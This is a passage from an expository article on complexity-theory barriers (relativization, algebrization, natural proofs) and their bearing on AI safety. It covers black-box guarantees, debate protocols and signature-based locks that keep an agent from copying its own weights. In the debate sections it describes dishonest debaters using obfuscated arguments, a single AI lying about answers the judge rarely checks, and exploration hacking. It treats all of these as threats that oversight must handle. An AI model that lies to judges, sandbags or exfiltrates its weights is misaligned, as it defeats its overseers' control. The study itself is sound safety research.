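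Adi Shamir extended the protocol to PSPACE. A typical PSPACE question has the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ ...", much like asking whether one player can win whatever the other does. Arithmetization turns "for every x" into the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" into the OR of those values. Each operation doubles the degree in the remaining variables, so 30 of them could raise it a billionfold. Shamir's protocol therefore needs extra rounds that reduce the degree by, in effect, replacing x² or x³ with x, which doesn't change the values at 0 and 1. This shows that PSPACE ⊆ IP. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation and compute the best prover's chance of success, so IP = PSPACE.

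This theorem fails for some oracles. Suppose an oracle contains no string of length 10, and a prover convinces a checker of this with probability at least 2/3 while the checker queries the oracle on at most 100 strings. If we add one string of length 10 to the oracle, the checker queries that string less than 10% of the time, averaged over the 1,024 possible choices. So for some choice, the same prover still convinces the checker more than half the time, even though the claim is now false. An interactive proof may accept a false claim at most a third of the time, so this one is invalid. Repeating the argument at increasing lengths, against every checker in turn, produces an oracle relative to which even coNP is not inside IP.

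Theorists were still finding such oracles in 2026. The oracle by Bouland and colleagues that puts BQP outside IP also helped answer a question from Fortnow's PhD thesis. He reports on the Computational Complexity blog that this result and work by Aaronson, Natarajan, Tal and Villányi together give the first oracle that separates IP from MIP, the class in which the checker questions several provers who can't talk to each other. Without an oracle, MIP equals NEXP, and the proof again uses arithmetization.

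### Algebrization

With an oracle, the sum-check protocol fails only at its last step. If the formula has a gate that queries an oracle A, the checker may need the value of A at a point such as (5, 7), but A is defined only on bits.

Aaronson and Wigderson enable the checker to finish the protocol by giving it access to an extension of A, written Ã. For every string length and every finite field, Ã includes a polynomial that agrees with A when its inputs are bits and whose degree in each variable is below a fixed constant. For instance, if the two-bit strings in A are 01, 10 and 11, one extension is Ã(x, y) = x + y − xy, so Ã(5, 7) = −23.

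They needed the idea because theorists had begun to combine arithmetization with diagonalization. The combination had produced circuit lower bounds that got past both relativization and the natural proofs barrier, and it was unclear how much further it could go. Aaronson and Wigderson define its limits as follows:

- an inclusion C ⊆ D algebrizes if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every extension Ã;
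- a separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every oracle A and every extension Ã.

Both definitions give the extension to the class where it makes the statement easier to prove. Aaronson and Wigderson chose this asymmetry because it ensures that every relativizing result also algebrizes, and because they didn't know how to prove IP = PSPACE when both classes have access to Ã.

| Statement | Status in early December 2026 | Does it algebrize? |
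|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | Proved | Yes |
| MIP = NEXP | Proved | Yes |
| MA_EXP ⊄ P/poly | Proved | Yes |
| P ≠ NP | Open | No |
| P = NP | Open | No |
| P = BPP | Open | No |
| NP ⊄ P/poly | Open | No |
| NEXP ⊄ P/poly | Open | No |

MA is the version of NP in which the checker may use random bits, and MA_EXP is its exponential-time counterpart. Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf proved that some MA_EXP problem has no polynomial-size circuits, and their argument shows why such results algebrize. Suppose all MA_EXP problems did have polynomial-size circuits. Then the problem of counting a formula's satisfying inputs would have them too. The prover in the sum-check protocol only has to count, so a certificate could be a circuit that plays the prover, and MA could solve counting problems. By a theorem of Toda, counting is enough to solve every problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.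 Scaled up to exponential time, this would put the exponential version of the second level inside MA_EXP, so all of its problems would have polynomial-size circuits. But Kannan had already proved that some of them don't. The proof algebrizes because the sum-check protocol algebrizes and every other step relativizes.

Proving each "No" entry requires an oracle. For P ≠ NP, the Go oracle A still works. A program can compute a suitable extension Ã of A with polynomial memory by adding up the contributions of all 0–1 inputs one at a time. NP^Ã and P^A therefore both equal PSPACE, so no algebrizing proof can separate NP from P.

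To show that P = NP doesn't algebrize either, Aaronson and Wigderson must hide a string from a program that can query both A and its polynomial version, Ã. Suppose the string has 10 bits and the program makes 100 queries. A multilinear polynomial in 10 variables (one with no squares or higher powers) has 1,024 coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at the 100 queried points still leaves at least 924 strings w for which some such polynomial m has m(w) = 1. Let δ be the multilinear polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other 0–1 input. The product m·δ is then zero at all 100 queried points and at all 0–1 inputs except w. If the program has seen only zeros, it can't tell whether the oracle is empty or contains w. At least 924 candidates for the hidden string therefore remain after 100 queries to Ã, just as they would after 100 queries to A.

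The product has degree up to 2 in each variable, so it need not be multilinear. This matters because a single query to a multilinear extension can reveal a lot about A. Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka noticed that the extension's value at (½, …, ½), multiplied by 2^n, is the number of strings of length n in A. For example, x + y − xy equals ¾ at (½, ½), and 4 × ¾ = 3, the number of two-bit strings in A.

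For multilinear extensions, Aaronson and Wigderson use communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question about data split between them. Alice gets the half of A whose strings start with 0, and Bob gets the other half. The value of Ã at any point is a weighted sum of one number that Alice can compute and one that Bob can, so they can answer each query with a short exchange. Any problem that needs a lot of communication therefore needs many queries, so existing results about communication imply limits on algebrizing proofs.

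Proving that some NP problem needs circuits of superlinear size also requires non-algebrizing techniques, and someone may have just done it. OpenAI's November 2026 proof that ω = 9/4 includes a superlinear lower bound on the size of tensor networks that test whether all the entries in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the proof-auditing website Go Check Yourself, describes a machine-checked translation from ordinary circuits into these networks. The translation extends the bound to circuits if a hardness statement in OpenAI's code holds. The list problem is in P and hence in NP, so such a bound for ordinary circuits can't have an algebrizing proof. P ≠ NP is much further off, since a circuit-based proof would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size, including n^100.

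### Refinements and newer barriers

*New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) explains a flaw in the definition of algebrization. Algebrizing results do not always combine into an algebrizing result. If someone used algebrizing techniques to prove both C ⊆ NEXP and C ⊄ P/poly for some class C, then NEXP ⊄ P/poly would follow, even though it doesn't algebrize. Written with oracles, the two results are C^A ⊆ NEXP^Ã and C^Ã ⊄ P^A/poly. The first concerns C^A and the second concerns C^Ã, so together they don't imply NEXP^Ã ⊄ P^A/poly. The "No" entries in the table therefore rule out a single algebrizing argument, but not quite every proof assembled from algebrizing parts.

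Theorists have proposed several repairs. Affine relativization closes the gap by giving the multilinear extension to the classes on both sides. In an axiomatic approach, theorists study what follows from a short list of assumptions about computation. Bounded relativization, the most recent repair, restricts which oracles count in an attempt to account for IP = PSPACE within the original framework of Baker and colleagues. Fortnow had tried a similar restriction in 1994, with oracles that contain their own extensions, the extensions of those extensions, and so on. IP = PSPACE holds relative to all of these oracles, but a barrier also requires separations relative to them, which Aaronson and Wigderson found extremely difficult to prove.

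Chen and colleagues derive their new barriers from a puzzle about missing strings. We can write any function of 3 bits as the string of its 8 outputs, and likewise for longer inputs. If we list the strings of all the functions that small circuits compute, proving a circuit lower bound amounts to finding a string that isn't on the list. When Alice and Bob each hold part of the list, they can find a missing string with little communication by using binary search. Chen and colleagues make the puzzle harder by asking for a string that differs from every x ⊕ y, where x is on Alice's list and y is on Bob's. They prove that finding one takes a lot of communication, even in some models with powerful extra resources.

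BPE is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in time 2^(O(n)). One consequence is that, relative to some oracle and its multilinear extension, every problem in BPE has circuits of linear size. Algebrizing techniques therefore can't prove even that some problem in BPE needs circuits of more than linear size. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar result, but only for extensions of degree 2 in each variable. The multilinear version also rules out affine relativizing proofs.

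The other consequences concern MA_E, a close relative of MA_EXP. The known lower bound holds at infinitely many input lengths, possibly with long gaps between them, and Chen and colleagues show that extending it to every length requires non-algebrizing techniques. The bound is also just short of half-exponential, meaning a function h with h(h(n)) ≈ 2^n, which is larger than any polynomial but far smaller than 2^n. They show that algebrizing techniques can't prove bounds beyond half-exponential for a natural subclass that covers one of the two cases in the known proof. Whether the same limit applies to all of MA_E is open.

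Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that every superpolynomial lower bound they knew of for general circuits algebrizes. Their claim does not cover arithmetic circuits or restricted circuits, and some lower bounds for restricted circuits come from faster algorithms. The 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concern arithmetic circuits, are harder to classify. Aaronson suspects there is an explanation for how they evade an arithmetic-circuit version of relativization, but does not yet know what it is. Even so, Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for handling the full power of computation, which separating classes such as P and NP would require.

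Old techniques can still produce new results. Chen and colleagues cite a recent relativizing proof that the exponential version of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy needs circuits of nearly the maximum possible size, about 2^n/n.

### Guarantees that treat the AI system as a black box

The developer who locks a model's dangerous behaviour behind a password might want an unconditional guarantee that no fast attacker who reads the weights can find a working password, except with tiny probability. If P = NP, such an attacker can recover a working password bit by bit, so the guarantee implies P ≠ NP, and this implication relativizes.

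Suppose a proof of the guarantee treats the model and the attacker as black boxes, using only their running times and answers. It would remain valid if both could consult the Go oracle. But an attacker with the Go oracle can break every such lock, so no such proof can exist. Arithmetizing the model's circuit doesn't help, because P ≠ NP doesn't algebrize either. The same reasoning applies to any guarantee that implies a separation blocked by both barriers, provided the implication also holds relative to oracles. A successful proof would have to use some fact about real computation that fails when everyone has the oracle and its extension.

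The hidden-string argument proves unconditionally that a verifier that only runs the model and looks at its outputs can't be both fast and always right, because the bad prompt may be one it never tried. In the worst case, this holds even if the verifier can also evaluate a low-degree extension of the model's behaviour. A fast exact verifier has to read the circuit, and the proof that it works has to use the circuit in a way that goes beyond arithmetization.

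Neither barrier affects a guarantee that does not imply an open separation or inclusion. For example, the one-line proof that a model with an output filter is safe treats the model as a black box.

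## Debate with human judgement as an oracle

The black box in the earlier examples was an AI system, but in debate it is the human supervisor. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train the systems by having them play it against each other.

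Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees this single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places. That is enough if both debaters always make the best statement available, because either would have switched to a better line if one existed.

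Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In a toy test, they had two debaters choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a weak classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

In the theoretical model, a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge, and the debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Debate then decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

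Suppose Alice and Bob debate the statement "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (x OR y) AND (y ≠ z)", where x, y and z are bits. Alice argues that it is true. She picks x, Bob picks y, and then Alice picks z. The judge plugs in the three bits, and Alice wins if the formula comes out true. Alice can always win by picking x = 1 and then setting z to the opposite of Bob's y, whereas if she picks x = 0, Bob can win with y = 0. The statement is true exactly when Alice has a way to always win. If Alice had to pick z before Bob picked y, Bob could win by copying z, so the corresponding statement, "there are an x and a z such that for every y, (x OR y) AND (y ≠ z)", is false.

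There are eight possible debates here, and the judge reads only one. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 possible debates, and the judge would read 100 bits.

Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete, so this game covers every problem in PSPACE. This can also be shown directly. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m memory states, so it either stops within 2^m steps or loops forever. Alice claims that it reaches "yes" within 2^m steps and reports the memory contents halfway through. If her claim is false, her account of at least one half of the run is false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then reports the midpoint of that half, and so on. After m rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

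Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to divide the 169 between the numbers below 500 and the rest, so at least one of the two counts will be wrong. About ten rounds later, the dispute is over whether one particular number is prime.

Conversely, as with interactive proofs, a program with polynomial memory can go through all possible debates and work out which side can force a win, so debate can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

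None of this needs an unproved assumption. But nobody has proved that PSPACE contains a problem a fast judge couldn't decide alone, so the claims that make debate attractive are still open.

| Claim about a polynomial-time judge | Equivalent to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE | | Proved |
| Debate decides more than the judge can alone | P ≠ PSPACE | Open, widely believed |
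| Debate decides more than the judge can by checking one AI's certificate | NP ≠ PSPACE | Open, widely believed |
| Letting Bob reply once to Alice's certificate already helps | NP ≠ coNP | Open, widely believed |

### Hubinger's catalogue and optimal play

Evan Hubinger extended this analysis to other training methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). In his definition, a proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human has a strategy that leads any optimally trained model to answer correctly. The human may consult the model during training, and the model can be arbitrarily capable.

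| Class | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Debate; amplification (imitating a human who can consult the model); recursive reward modelling (models help a human to reward other models) |
| EXP (exponential time) | Market making (one model predicts the human's conclusion, another looks for arguments that change the prediction) |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination (debaters can question separate copies of each other) |
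| R (everything that some always-halting program decides) | Amplification or market making, with pointers to texts too long to read |

The entries are lower bounds, and Hubinger later found that amplification without pointers reaches EXP. In the original proof for amplification, the human takes the memory state of some program, carries out one step, then asks the model what the program will eventually output from the new state. A model that imitates this human perfectly must always give the program's final output. With pointers, the memory no longer has to fit into something a human can read, so the same proof works for programs that run for any length of time.

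No real model could do this for programs that run for 10^100 steps, and a commenter on the post objected that if we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, we can't build optimal debaters either, so safety arguments about optimal debaters don't apply to the ones we train. The objection assumes P ≠ PSPACE, the same conjecture that would make debate more powerful than its judge. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time program can play every debate optimally. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited data gives some reason to trust it. That seems right, but it means the catalogue ranks training signals, not the systems that training produces. Irving and colleagues offered their complexity results only as analogies.

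### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for debaters with unlimited computing power and models human judgement as an oracle O. A person answers the judge's queries to O, while the AI system handles the debaters' queries by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

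The task is to run a program M, which takes T steps and may query O along the way. M might go through a long contract and ask, for each clause, whether a careful lawyer would accept it. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of M, including the predicted human answers.
2. Bob points to a step that is wrong, or accepts the result.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one query to O.

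An honest Bob also runs M, so he finds any mistake Alice has made. If she has made none, any step he picks will pass the check. The honest side needs about T log T steps, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs a constant number of human answers, however large T is, and time proportional to ℓ log T, where ℓ is the length of a question to O.

These requirements apply to debates with cross-examination, where the judge reads only selected parts of the transcript. Without cross-examination, the debaters use the halving procedure, and the judge's time grows with the amount of memory M uses. The protocol also covers tasks such as drafting the contract. Alice produces a solution, and the debaters argue over whether M would accept it.

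Debate's saving in human judgement can be proved without resolving any open complexity question, because the proof counts queries to the human-judgement oracle O rather than computing time. Suppose a machine M asks O 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes-answers is odd. An unaided judge has to ask all 10,000, because a single unknown answer could reverse the result. With debate, the judge needs to ask only one of them.

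People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to an oracle that answers yes with some probability. Errors of about 1/T in the predicted probabilities can add up over T steps, so the researchers assume that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability that M outputs yes shifts by at most Kδ. In their example, M reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study, predicting that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and checks whether the proportion is close enough to three-quarters.

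The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below √T. Even for K = 1, the protocol as published uses millions of human answers about the disputed step, though constants in such proofs are usually loose.

### Why the theorem has to relativize

Nobody has a circuit for human judgement, so a theorem about debate has to relativize, meaning that it holds whatever the oracle O is, even though proofs that relativize are too weak to settle P versus NP. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which holds that interactive proof results are relevant to AI safety only if they relativize.

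The formula game meets the requirement. If the formula refers to O, the judge waits until the debaters have chosen all the bits and then queries O directly. *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow, 1994) gives the underlying lemma that quantified formulas with oracle clauses are complete for PSPACE with the same oracle. The programs must be limited to questions of polynomial length, because otherwise a program with little memory could ask exponentially long ones. This proof can't establish that debate beats an unaided judge on time, because P and PSPACE are equal relative to the Go oracle.

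With only one AI system, the natural tool would be the sum-check protocol behind IP = PSPACE, but its last step could require a person to answer a question encoded with numbers such as 5 and 7 instead of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two papers from 1994 to show that the problem isn't limited to this protocol. Richard Chang, Benny Chor and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ relative to a random oracle, with probability 1.

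The other paper, Fortnow's, covers the PCP theorem, which states that any NP certificate can be rewritten so that a randomized checker needs to read only a few of its bits. Fortnow hides a string of length n^(2k) in an oracle and lets the checker read n^k bits of a proof that the string exists. For each random choice the checker makes, those bits can lead it to at most 2^(n^k) different sets of queries. These are far too few to cover the 2^(n^(2k)) possible strings, so there is a string the checker almost never queries.

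IP = PSPACE is false for some oracles, and the argument for this also shows why a single AI system isn't enough for the odd-or-even task. If the judge asks people only 100 of the 10,000 questions, there is some question the judge asks at most 1% of the time, and the AI system can lie about that answer with little risk of being caught. Lying this way takes no extra computing power, so assuming that the AI system is computationally limited doesn't help. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for random oracles. In a debate, Bob would point to the false answer.

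Chen, Kalai and Xi would still like to avoid the second debater, because debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful. They found two conditions under which one AI system is enough. The first is that M is robust, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The AI system commits to a full list of questions and answers with a cryptographic hash, so it can't change them later, and proves that the list leads to the claimed output. The judge then picks 2/ε questions from the list at random and asks people to answer them. With ε = 1%, that is 200 questions, whether M uses ten thousand answers or ten million. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, all 200 checks pass with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the procedure lowers this further.

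The odd-or-even task fails this condition as badly as possible. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Their other condition is that O is a low-degree polynomial that the judge can also query at inputs other than 0s and 1s. This condition could suit a database but is unlikely to suit a person.

### How much the judge has to read

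Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of the input and the debate a judge has to read. If a circuit of s gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, then the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits.

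If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs to read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2^k different positions, depending on the values of those bits. The functions for which O(log n) bits suffice are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, or PSPACE with advice.

It would be hard to prove that judges need much more than this minimum. Proving that a judge must read log₂ n + 6 bits for some NP problem would also prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and in early 2026 the best proven bound was about 5n. A larger circuit bound, such as the superlinear one that may follow from OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof, would not by itself show that judges have to read more.

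### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument in steps that people can judge, and such an argument may be impossibly long. A model might use efficient heuristics from its training that no person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) adds a second oracle to represent what the AI systems know and people don't. Suppose a solution takes a million steps that an AI system can judge, and each expands into a million steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out takes 10^12 steps. If Alice wrote out the million AI steps and expanded only the one Bob chose, the debate would take about two million steps.

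This shortcut works only if Bob knows which step to choose. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, which nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. If the honest debater picks a claim at random at every stage, the debate almost always ends at a true statement.

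The judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments often have this form too. In one honest argument about icebergs, less than half of the tree had around 30 nodes, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with polynomial-time debaters, we can trust only conclusions in MA (the version of NP with a randomized checker), which is far short of PSPACE.

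The problem depends on the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. If a fast program can check each step, then finding the flawed step is an NP search problem, so an honest debater could always find the flaw if P = NP.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. After d rounds, they reach a question for human judgement. Alice's reward increases the further Bob's estimates are from the human answer, or from his own estimates in the next round, but she loses reward if she misjudges the direction.

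Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either, so she will most likely choose a range without a factor, where Bob's estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If she splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to one point at most. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

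One half of the main theorem is that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob only moderately more complex than Alice keeps her average payoff low. The proof starts with Bob guessing uniformly and adjusts his probabilities whenever some test available to Alice can distinguish them from the truth by at least δ, which can happen only about 2^q/δ² times. The resulting Bob is a circuit that can call Alice as a subroutine. Its size is proportional to 2^(3q), so q has to be small. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers and takes exponential time, so the theorem guarantees that a good opponent exists, but training still has to find one.

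The other half is that an honest Alice can win, but only if Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and the decomposition is stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of randomly changing the true answers to the subclaims so that each is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the main claim changes with probability at most ρε.

If a claim is true only when all ten of its subclaims are true, ρ is 10. When one subclaim chosen at random is false, each has only a 10% chance of being false, but the main claim is certainly false. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could reject a true claim and then give almost correct probabilities for its subclaims, with hardly any penalty.

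Stability is a condition on how Alice breaks down the problem, not a complexity conjecture, so a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't make any argument more stable. The theorem is proved, but it guarantees little for a proof in which every line matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and leave the fuzzier ones to debate. An unstable argument can't help a dishonest Alice, because the first half of the theorem doesn't assume stability. But when the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct answer that both debaters know.

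Stability also determines how many debates training requires. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), so developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With q = 12 subclaims per claim and d = 5 levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ = 4, compared with about 250,000 if Bob picks subclaims at random. But with q = 12, the factor 2^(3q) in the size of Bob's circuit is about 69 billion.

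An earlier version of the definition used conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Open problems

Several questions in AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* concern this theorem. AISI suspects that constructing the estimator requires exponential time, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks whether the estimator can be smaller, and whether some protocol can bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation. Most real tasks have at least one unstable point, such as the interpretation of the question, where a mistake ruins everything that follows. Evidence that looks independent may also come from a single source, which would make an argument less stable than it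 seems.

A debater might avoid making its best arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that developers therefore need evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward.

A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for one that is systematically wrong, so if people consistently misjudge some kind of question, even a perfect debate gives the answer that follows from their mistakes. Irving discusses ways to reduce this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), and AISI asks for a protocol in which the estimator can block questions that exploit known human biases.

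## Natural proofs and guarantees that rest on an AI's limited computing power

Debate makes use of AI systems' computing power, but a developer might instead rely on its limits. Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers, and the servers will copy the model's weights to an outside address only if a security officer has digitally signed the command. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing one without the matching secret key should be infeasible. A valid signature for the copy command exists, and the agent could recognise it almost instantly, so the developer wants a guarantee that no efficient AI can find it.

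### Why the guarantee implies P ≠ NP

Let R(x, y) be a fast program that accepts if y is a bad output in situation x. In the example, x is the public key and the forbidden command, and y is a valid signature. The guarantee means at least that every polynomial-time AI fails to produce a bad output in some situation where one exists.

If P = NP, this guarantee is false, because an AI could find a bad output one bit at a time, as in the verifier example. A 512-bit signature would take 512 questions of the form "does some valid signature begin with these bits?", and each is an NP question. So any proof of the guarantee would also prove P ≠ NP. Aaronson makes the same point about cryptography in general. Finding a secret key is an NP search problem, so a practical algorithm for P = NP would break essentially all the encryption used on the internet.

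A trained network is a circuit, and nobody knows in advance which weights training will find, so a cautious developer would want the guarantee to cover every network of polynomial size. If NP were contained in P/poly, a network of that size could forge signatures by using small circuits to answer the 512 questions one after another. This stronger guarantee therefore implies NP ⊄ P/poly, a circuit lower bound. The guarantee must also cover many situations at each input length, because with only one public key and one forbidden command, some network would have the right signature stored in its weights, even if nobody knew how to find those weights.

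Most theorists believe both P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ P/poly, so neither implication is a reason to doubt the guarantee. But the implications mean that proving the guarantee unconditionally would require a breakthrough in lower bounds.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that a signature scheme is secure. It would mean only that every fast program for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances, which might be rare, whereas a signature scheme has to resist forgery for almost every key. P ≠ NP also wouldn't stop an AI system from being dangerous in other ways. Aaronson points out that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve arbitrary NP problems, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

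The implication no longer holds if the AI system can't run the check R itself. Suppose the servers ask for a random 128-bit code, stored on a separate machine that locks after ten wrong attempts. An agent that has seen nothing derived from the code guesses it with probability at most 10/2^128, however much computing power it has and whether or not P = NP. The developer must still keep the code from leaking to an agent that runs the company's servers, which may be hard but isn't a problem in complexity theory. Cryptography has similar exceptions, such as the one-time pad, which needs very long shared keys but no computational assumption.

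### What makes a proof natural

Relativization and algebrization rule out many ways of proving P ≠ NP. The natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich published in 1993, specifically concerns circuit lower bounds.

A function f of n bits has a truth table, the list of its N = 2^n outputs. For n = 20, the table has about a million entries. Almost every function is hard to compute. We can describe a circuit of 10,000 gates on 20 inputs by choosing a type and two inputs for each gate. This gives fewer than 2^29 options per gate, and so fewer than 2^290,000 circuits in total. But there are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, so these circuits compute less than a 2^(−750,000) fraction of them.

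The hard part is to show that a particular function, such as an NP-complete one, belongs to this overwhelming majority. An obvious strategy is to find a property that no easy function has, and then show that the chosen function has it. Razborov and Rudich call the property natural against a class C of circuits if it is

- constructive: a program that reads the truth table can decide whether f has the property in time polynomial in N;
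- large: at least a share 1/n^k of all functions of n bits have it, for some fixed k;
- useful: no function that circuits in C compute has it, once n is large enough.

A natural proof is a proof of a circuit lower bound that relies on such a property. The first condition allows a long running time because the table's length is exponential in n. For n = 20, a test that takes N² steps, about a trillion, counts as fast.

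### A natural proof about parity

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. In the 1980s, Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that polynomial-size AC⁰ circuits can't compute it. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and their AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.

The classic proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 0 among the inputs of an AND gate forces its output to 0, and a single 1 forces an OR gate to 1. Suppose we fix nine bits in ten, each to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The probability that an AND gate reading 20 input bits receives no 0 is then 0.55^20, or about 6 in a million. Gates with few inputs may remain unfixed, but a later step can deal with them. Repeating this layer by layer shrinks the circuit until its output depends on only a constant number of bits. Parity with some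 bits fixed is still parity, or its negation, on all the remaining bits, so the circuit can't have been computing it.

The proof also yields a test that works on any function. The test counts how often the output changes between two inputs that differ in one bit, over all such pairs. For n = 20 there are 10,485,760 pairs. Parity changes on all of them, while the AND of all 20 bits changes on only 20. For functions that small AC⁰ circuits compute, the share of pairs on which the output changes shrinks towards zero as n grows. Let the property be that the output changes on at least 40% of pairs.

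This property is constructive, because counting the pairs takes little longer than reading the table. It is useful against AC⁰, and it is large, because a random function changes on about half of all pairs, so virtually every function passes. The proof about parity therefore also gives a fast method of certifying that random functions are hard for AC⁰.

### How a natural property breaks a cipher

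Theorists once hoped to extend such arguments to stronger and stronger circuits, up to P/poly. Razborov and Rudich showed that once the circuits were strong enough, the test would break cryptography.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_s, one for each key s, that a small circuit can compute given the key but that look random without it. This argument assumes an unusually strong attacker, which sees the whole truth table and can run for time polynomial in N. The attacker must still have only a negligible advantage in telling the table of f_s, for a random key s, from a table of N coin flips. It may not have time to try every key, because a key of n² bits has N^n possible values, which is more than any fixed power of N.

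Now suppose someone has a property that is natural against P/poly. The attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker receives a truth table, which comes either from a random key or from coin flips.
2. The attacker tests whether the table has the property. By constructiveness, this takes time polynomial in N.
3. If the table came from coin flips, it has the property with probability at least 1/n^k, by largeness.
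4. If the table came from a key, it never has the property, by usefulness, because f_s has a small circuit.

The probabilities in the two cases differ by at least 1/n^k, which isn't negligible, so f_s isn't pseudorandom. For example, if one random function in 20 has the property, the attacker can ask for 100 tables. With probability above 99%, at least one has the property if they all come from coin flips, whereas none does if they all come from keys.

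So if P/poly contains pseudorandom functions this strong, no natural proof can show that NP ⊄ P/poly. The same argument applies to any other class of circuits that contains them.

This is a particular problem for the developer, because the guarantee about signatures is itself a claim that some cryptography is secure. Suppose a natural property is useful against circuits of size t(n) = 2^√n. It then breaks pseudorandom functions with keys of up to roughly m = 2^√n bits, in time polynomial in 2^n. Since n = (log₂ m)², that time is roughly m^(log m), only slightly more than polynomial in the key length. A natural proof that breaking a cipher takes time 2^√n would therefore provide a much faster way to break it. In general, Aaronson explains, no natural proof can show that factoring takes more than half-exponential time.

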